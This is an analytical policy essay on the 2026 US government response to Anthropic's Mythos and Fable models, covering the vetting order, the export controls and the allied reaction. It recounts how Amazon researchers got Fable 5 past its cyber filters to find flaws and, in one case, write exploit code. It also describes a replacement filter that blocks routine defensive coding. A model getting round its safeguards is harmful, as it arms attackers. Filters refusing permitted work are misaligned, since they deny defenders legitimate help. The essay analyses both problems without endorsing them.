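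With *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model to search their own systems for flaws, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June it had extended access to about 150 more organisations.

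Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to offer equally capable models widely once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs. Others often left out that condition when they described the decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* says the company announced that Mythos was too powerful for public release, and then "released that model anyway" in June. The June release was Claude Fable 5, which had the safeguards Anthropic had said it would need. The release was consistent with Anthropic's plan, though it is fair to ask whether the safeguards were good enough.

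### "A cyber weapon called Mythos"

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports comments made on a podcast by David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks added that this made everyone very worried, and that there was "some truth to it" because the model did have advanced cyber capabilities.

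Sacks was paraphrasing private conversations, so his account cannot establish which words Amodei used. It also differs from the published documents. Carlini and colleagues describe a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not specifically trained to attack computers. Its skill at attacking them came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made it better at repairing flaws. An official who hears "weapon" will think of keeping the model from enemies and may overlook the hospital or bank that needs it to repair software.

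The phrase has some basis, though, since one user can attack with the same tool that another uses for repairs. In June the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relayed a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks.

### Senator Warner and the classified systems

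On June 11, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. He said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests before companies release their most advanced models, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

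The Economist quoted Warner accurately and identified him as vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, which relied on that article, wrongly placed the remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing. Its headline also left out Warner and Rudd and changed "our classified systems" to "NSA classified systems." These changes made a senator's account of what a general had told him look like an established fact about a break-in at the NSA.

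On June 23 a US official confirmed part of the story. Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that the official described a red-team exercise, in which the government tests its own defences, rather than an outside breach. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

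There is good evidence that a test took place and that the model found flaws, but the claim that it broke into almost everything within hours rests on Warner's recollection of a conversation. His sentence leaves out the details needed to interpret the result: how many systems the testers tried, what access the model had at the start, how much the testers helped, and how quickly skilled people could have done the same. The British institute published most of these details for its own tests, and they considerably changed what the results meant.

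Experts also disagree about how exceptional the model is. In June, more than 100 security specialists and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models for such work. They had a reason to play down the difference, because they were asking the government to lift the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cheng and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found a large lead in writing complete exploits, and ExploitBench's creators had checked the team's results on that benchmark.

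Both sides can be right, since other models may be good enough for an ordinary security audit even if Mythos writes better exploits. Mythos's lead was also likely to be short. Cheng and colleagues themselves predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that models already had sophisticated cyber abilities in 2025, and still calls for urgent government action. If many developers will soon have such models, restricting one of them mainly gives people time to repair software.

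### The order of June 2

The White House had been working on a response since spring. Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026), and the final version set the limit at 30.

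The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework under which developers would submit models that scored above a threshold. The order calls these models "covered frontier models". The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Those partners get access before the public does, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days often given in news reports.

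Three departments share the design work: the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, after consulting CISA and others. CISA also has to help local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new Treasury-led clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

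Those last two provisions closely match Anthropic's warning about a race to repair software. The order also rules out using its vetting section to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But it covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually helpful with biology could fall outside it.

### CAISI stops publishing

The order does not name the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit. In early May, CAISI had announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, along with updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role, through CAISI's parent institute.

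A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could keep testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

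CAISI was already in a weak position. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

The objections came from both parties. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also said CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

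There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as flaws in classified systems and test questions that developers could train on. But the British institute published scores, numbers of attempts and limitations without revealing anything an attacker could use. CAISI has published no similar reports, so the best-known American finding about Mythos is a single sentence from Warner.

By November the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still had no permanent director. It was not publishing its research. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. The unit receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

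### Who decided to hold back each model

From April to September 2026, companies limited access to several leading models for different reasons. Only some of the limits came from the government.

| Model | Limit | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected defenders only | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | No access for foreign nationals, so Anthropic switched both off | The US government, by compulsory order |
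| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | About 20 approved customers | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 30 | Withheld from the general public | Google |

OpenAI disliked the arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default" and hoped for a wider release within weeks. It judged that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what people could do by combining Sol with other tools.

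Reports differ on how much control the government had. An Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne says that the administration approved each customer. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) says only that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities.

The voluntary framework did not exist yet, and the agencies had until August 1 to finish it. Two weeks earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which made the administration's request to OpenAI harder to refuse. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who got access, without a law or process for doing so.

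Google's decision looks more like Anthropic's in April. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. There is no public evidence that the government asked for this, but government test results are secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that a test influenced Google.

### How vetting works in late 2026

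Negotiations with the companies were under way by early July, as Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reports. The White House announced in August that the framework was finished, but refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The June order gives the outline:

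1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as covered.
2. Officials run the classified cyber tests, and the NSA's director decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

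On August 4, officials showed the framework to more than ten companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives details from the meeting. The framework covers only closed models, and officials said they would not test open-weight models for now. The threshold is secret. Cairncross shares the lead with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries.

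Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies to obtain the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the contents only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

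At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan built on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

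### Does vetting fit the warning better than a ban?

A ban on models that can write exploits would also take them away from the people who repair software. Vetting lets defenders use a model first, as Anthropic had recommended, and relies on tests of what the model can do instead of a proxy such as training compute. If officials wrongly classify a model as dangerous, the order delays the developer by some weeks but does not prohibit the model.

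However, thirty days is a short time to repair software. Anthropic's disclosure rules give a program's maintainers up to 135 days before the company publishes a flaw. Most of the repair work would therefore have to happen during the partners' early access, for which the order sets no minimum length.

The exemption for open-weight models is a more serious gap, since testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw once they are out. If the forecast by Cheng and colleagues is right, models as capable as Mythos Preview will be widely available by May 2027, and some of them may be open-weight. A voluntary American scheme would do little about foreign developers who chose not to take part, but it could at least cover American developers.

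Because the framework is secret, nobody outside the process can tell whether the tests are any good or whether the threshold covers too many models or too few, so outside researchers can't point out errors. The government could publish the kinds of tasks, the scores and the number of models it has classified as covered without revealing the test questions.

The scheme may also not be truly voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that it amounts to "soft compliance", because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a model as a security risk. The June 2 order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic, which had been cooperating with government tests.

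## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary vetting. Both products use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Fable 5 was available to anyone but has strict filters on cybersecurity requests. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted both products after hearing of a way round those filters.

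### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told government officials about the release several times beforehand and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The think tank CEPA says the United States and Britain both reviewed Fable 5 before launch.

That week, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws when its filters should have stopped it. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

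The government heard about the bypass partly by chance. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's competitors. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called officials that evening and the next morning.

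On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., imposing export controls on both models. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

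### The talks and the reversal

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had deadlocked by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts believe no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick while Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction, according to people quoted by Fortune (2026). On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's. It did not mention Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of permitted organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce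 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other organisations, at home and abroad, could have access to Mythos 5.

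### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on a single company. He told Anthropic that it needed an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to a German engineer in Seattle as well as one in Berlin. Violations could lead to civil and criminal penalties.

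Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A company that sells machine tools can check each buyer's papers before shipping, but Anthropic was serving what it described as hundreds of millions of people over the internet. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreign nationals live in the United States. Licensing was also impractical, because the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for details such as each foreign person's résumé and passport.

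Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products, so the new rule mainly affected people in other countries, foreigners living in the United States, and Americans, whom Anthropic could not distinguish from foreigners. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that some of them might be the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass.

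### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter rests on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the bureau to require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

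The main legal dispute is whether giving someone access to a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

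The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

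Rozenshtein suggested a different basis, that an answer containing information needed for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. But this would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

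No judge settled the question during the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) also published a June 18 letter to the department questioning how far the new use of export powers might extend.

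### Two accounts of the refusal

David Sacks gave the administration's version on X, writing that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's version differs on almost every important point.

| Disputed point | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass gave users | The "operability of a cyber weapon", in Sacks's words | A few minor flaws that other public models also find |
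| The company's response | It refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything, and the first call gave no details |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Reason for the order | A reluctant last resort | A misunderstanding |

The administration has a better argument than Sacks's comparison with a weapon. Anthropic itself had warned that the model behind Fable 5 was too dangerous for the public without safeguards. When a trusted tester gets past those safeguards within days of launch, officials can't know that afternoon how much else will get through. Taking the product down for a few days costs the company money, but leaving it up might help attackers break into systems, and a later shutdown would not undo the damage. Lawrence also reports that the government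 had told Anthropic to expect this release to be the first test of the June 2 order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the export controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic's best argument is that if one narrow bypass is enough to force a recall, no company could release a new model. Every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and Anthropic had said at launch that Fable 5's would too. The company and outside testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he wanted third-party assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions.

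The two accounts of the refusal may describe the same conversations. Anthropic told officials that the bypass was minor and kept the model running, which would look like a refusal to anyone who thought the bypass was serious. But Anthropic needed up to two and a half weeks to train and test a better filter, so withdrawing the models was the only part of the demand it could have met within the 90-minute deadline. It could have voluntarily paused Fable 5 for a short time while it examined the report, which might have spared defenders a much longer interruption.

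### What Amazon's report showed

Amazon did not release its report during the dispute. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the 2013 export controls on intrusion software, read a copy that Anthropic gave her privately. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She wrote in a post for Luta Security that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She considered the model's output ordinary defensive work, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report.

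Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the attack demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This baseline comparison, which the 2023 warnings about chatbots and biological weapons had lacked, suggests that the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new.

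However, the comparison doesn't show what else the bypass might have unlocked. Because Haiku 4.5 can exploit the same flaw, only a test on harder targets would show whether the bypass also gets Fable 5 to find difficult, unknown flaws. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, gave a partial answer in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that Fable 5 could not search an entire operating system kernel for security flaws on request, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. In his view, only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully automated attacks. Lawrence, by contrast, reports that the bypass unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, but gives no test results.

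The design of Anthropic's filters helps explain how a real bypass could be nearly harmless. The filters deliberately block many requests that are probably innocent, so that anyone who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says Amazon's technique stayed within it. But a wider margin also increases the number of harmless things a tester can truthfully report as a successful jailbreak. An official who hears only that somebody has "bypassed the safeguards" can't tell whether the tester reached dangerous abilities or only the margin.

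Jassy's remark about other companies' models also had no effect on the order, which applied only to Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On that reasoning, it hardly mattered that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results, because the officials were worried about what the model could do without its filters. Anthropic's response to the report therefore seems not to have addressed the government's concern about the model itself.

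### The open letter and the interests involved

On June 14, Stamos and other security professionals published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), addressed to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The letter had 54 signatories at first (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*) and later more than 100. They included Moussouris, as well as the chief executive of the security company Sophos and the founder of Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software for bugs.

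The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks openly in future. They disagreed among themselves about whether AI needs regulation, but wanted any rules to meet four conditions:

- a basis in scientific tests, with advice from industry and universities
- a democratic process for writing them
- transparent and fair enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems
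- no more restriction than public safety requires.

The letter is good evidence of what security teams need, because many of the signatories do this work every day, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, and the letter presents their account of it as an "understanding". The signatories' argument that other models are nearly as good at finding flaws also weakens their claim about how much losing Fable 5 harmed defenders. They might reply that even a small advantage matters when defenders are racing to repair software, but they did not estimate how large Fable 5's advantage was.

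Nearly everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Anthropic had filed paperwork to go public and badly needed its best product back. It also chose which outside expert would see the report. Moussouris runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. The administration was already in court against Anthropic over another matter.

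Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and a shutdown would hurt that investment, so Amazon is unlikely to have invented or exaggerated the problem for profit. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls.

### Three other possible motives

If Amazon's report was the real reason for the order, the government answered a narrow finding with a very broad rule. Reporters have identified other motives, some of which would make this a poor example of a misread warning.

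The order was partly due to suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its talks with the company about the jailbreak and the controls. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom denied having ties to China, and a source close to Anthropic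 said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

Amazon's jailbreak got past Fable 5's filters, but it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer filters to get past and was available only to vetted organisations. A worry about who was receiving Mythos 5 would explain that, and would also account for the regulation on foreign military intelligence. Officials may well have had a separate concern about each model, since the two returned on different terms. Mythos 5 came back first, for American organisations on an approved list, while Fable 5 came back only after Anthropic had built a new filter.

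If so, the Mythos half of the order was not a response to Amazon's warning, and researchers could not have prevented it by describing the bypass more carefully. It was still blunt, because the government could have cut off one suspect company without cutting off every foreigner.

The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Washington Post. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* traces the clash partly to June 2, when Anthropic announced it was adding 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. On this account, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to impose export controls that some of them already wanted.

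That makes the case a much weaker example of one report leading to a rule. But the NSA's pressure probably stemmed from the abilities that Anthropic had described in April. Officials who already thought of Mythos as a weapon would have been inclined to see any bypass as serious, so the misreading would have begun before Amazon tested anything.

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Just Security said the government's reason for singling out Anthropic's models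 was unclear, and that some observers suspected the company had become a target.

If the order was a punishment, researchers can learn nothing from it about how to report dangerous capabilities, because the content of the report would not have mattered. The evidence for this motive is weaker than for the other two. Hegseth's satisfaction does not show that he had any part in the decision, and Sacks denied a connection. The administration had also approved Anthropic's list of partners some weeks earlier, and it lifted the controls in under three weeks even though the Pentagon dispute continued. Mistrust from that dispute could still have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances about the bypass.

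The order most likely had a mixture of causes. Wired's sources said that the concerns about SK Telecom and Fable 5 had compounded each other, and the timing fits. Amazon's report explains why the government acted on June 12, and the older worries explain much of why it went so far. A misread warning therefore accounts for only part of the order, and nobody outside the government can say how much.

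### What defenders lost

Approved American organisations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and ordinary users went without Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5. Stamos argued that the order took away the best tools while Chinese groups were stockpiling software flaws. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, similarly told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

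In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Matthew Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind America's. If defenders have that long to repair their software, an 18-day interruption uses up roughly 7% to 20% of the time. The real loss was probably smaller, because defenders could still use models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Teams could also catch up later, so the lost time did not necessarily mean fewer repairs. None of the critics counted flaws that stayed open because of the order.

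The shutdown may have had some security benefit too. If the bypass could have unlocked more dangerous abilities, attackers had 18 fewer days to discover that. But other models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed in use, so the order didn't remove the ability the researchers had demonstrated.

### The reaction among allies

The order came days before a G7 summit in France. Fortune (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way there that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to learn from the episode and diversify. European officials were annoyed partly because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI chip and critical mineral supply chains. Euronews (2026) quoted a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, challenging Washington to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

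President Emmanuel Macron of France called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of advanced models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives about giving allies access through trusted partners.

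Some Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off their technology at will. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the government may have had a legitimate security concern and that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost access as well, which supports this view. But a hospital in Lyon that loses a security tool overnight has the same problem whatever the motive. And when access partly returned on June 26, American organisations got it back first.

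William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find or develop alternatives, as happened with satellites and encryption. He also warns that loose controls let rivals acquire dangerous technology. Allies' reactions at the G7 show that they wanted alternatives, but it would take years to see whether the 18-day order led them to build any.

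### A filter that blocks more than the bypass

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may answer, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

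Moussouris predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Her first claim was too strong, given the 99% figure, but the second was right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Large organisations may qualify for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but most small ones never will. She also expects other American companies to make their filters oversensitive so that the government doesn't single them out.

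Anthropic published how often the new filter blocks the reported technique but not how often it blocks harmless requests, so it is hard to judge how much the filter hinders defenders. The benefit seems small if Anthropic's own tests are right, because Haiku 4.5 can do what the filter stops Fable 5 from doing. Widening the filter also blocks more harmless behaviour, which the next tester could elicit and report as a jailbreak. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun work on a common scale for jailbreak severity, which might help officials recognise such cases.

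### The department's later explanation

After the department lifted the controls, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

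This evaluation was probably not mainly about the bypass, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Lutnick sent the letter, and officials had heard from Jassy only the day before. Kessler's answer fits better with a longer-standing concern about Mythos, like the one attributed to the NSA.

When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI, the department's AI testing unit, does such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That is an odd finding from the unit whose assessments supposedly justified the order, though strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and Anthropic does not say when the researchers reached this view. CAISI could not clarify this publicly because the White House had told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

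Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but the bureau does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. A review might have caught the mismatch between a regulation about certain countries' military intelligence services and a rule that applied to every foreigner. It would also have delayed the order, and the letter is designed to save time.

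Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the department increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but told another Democrat, Ami Bera, that companies now know the bureau has "tools" it can use if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 order.

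## When a blunt restriction is justified and when it backfires

One advantage of blunt restrictions is speed. Anthropic switched off two AI models less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. A carefully drafted law would have taken months, and on June 12 nobody could be sure there was that much time.

### Rules and standards

In law and economics, a *rule* fixes what is forbidden before people act, as a speed limit does. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards whether somebody broke it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Writing a rule takes more work, because lawmakers have to gather the facts and settle the details in advance. But a standard is harder to apply, because people have to guess what it requires and an official has to work out the answer for each case. Rules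 are therefore the better choice when similar cases come up often.

Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $1,000 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $21,000 per case. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 200 cases ($4 million ÷ $20,000). Orders for synthetic DNA easily exceed that number, so a fixed list of dangerous sequences makes sense. There may be too few very large AI models for a rule to be cheaper. With 81 models projected to exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, officials could examine each one if they have people who can do it.

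Kaplow (2012) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how detailed a law should be is a separate question from when officials settle its content. Most blunt restrictions are simple rules, which cost agencies little to write or apply. The burden falls on the people they cover needlessly, so an agency that looks only at its own budget will choose them too often.

A flat prohibition is also hard to argue with, whereas a user can lie to get around a rule that depends on their purpose. Numerical thresholds are easier to avoid, since a developer can train a model just below the limit.

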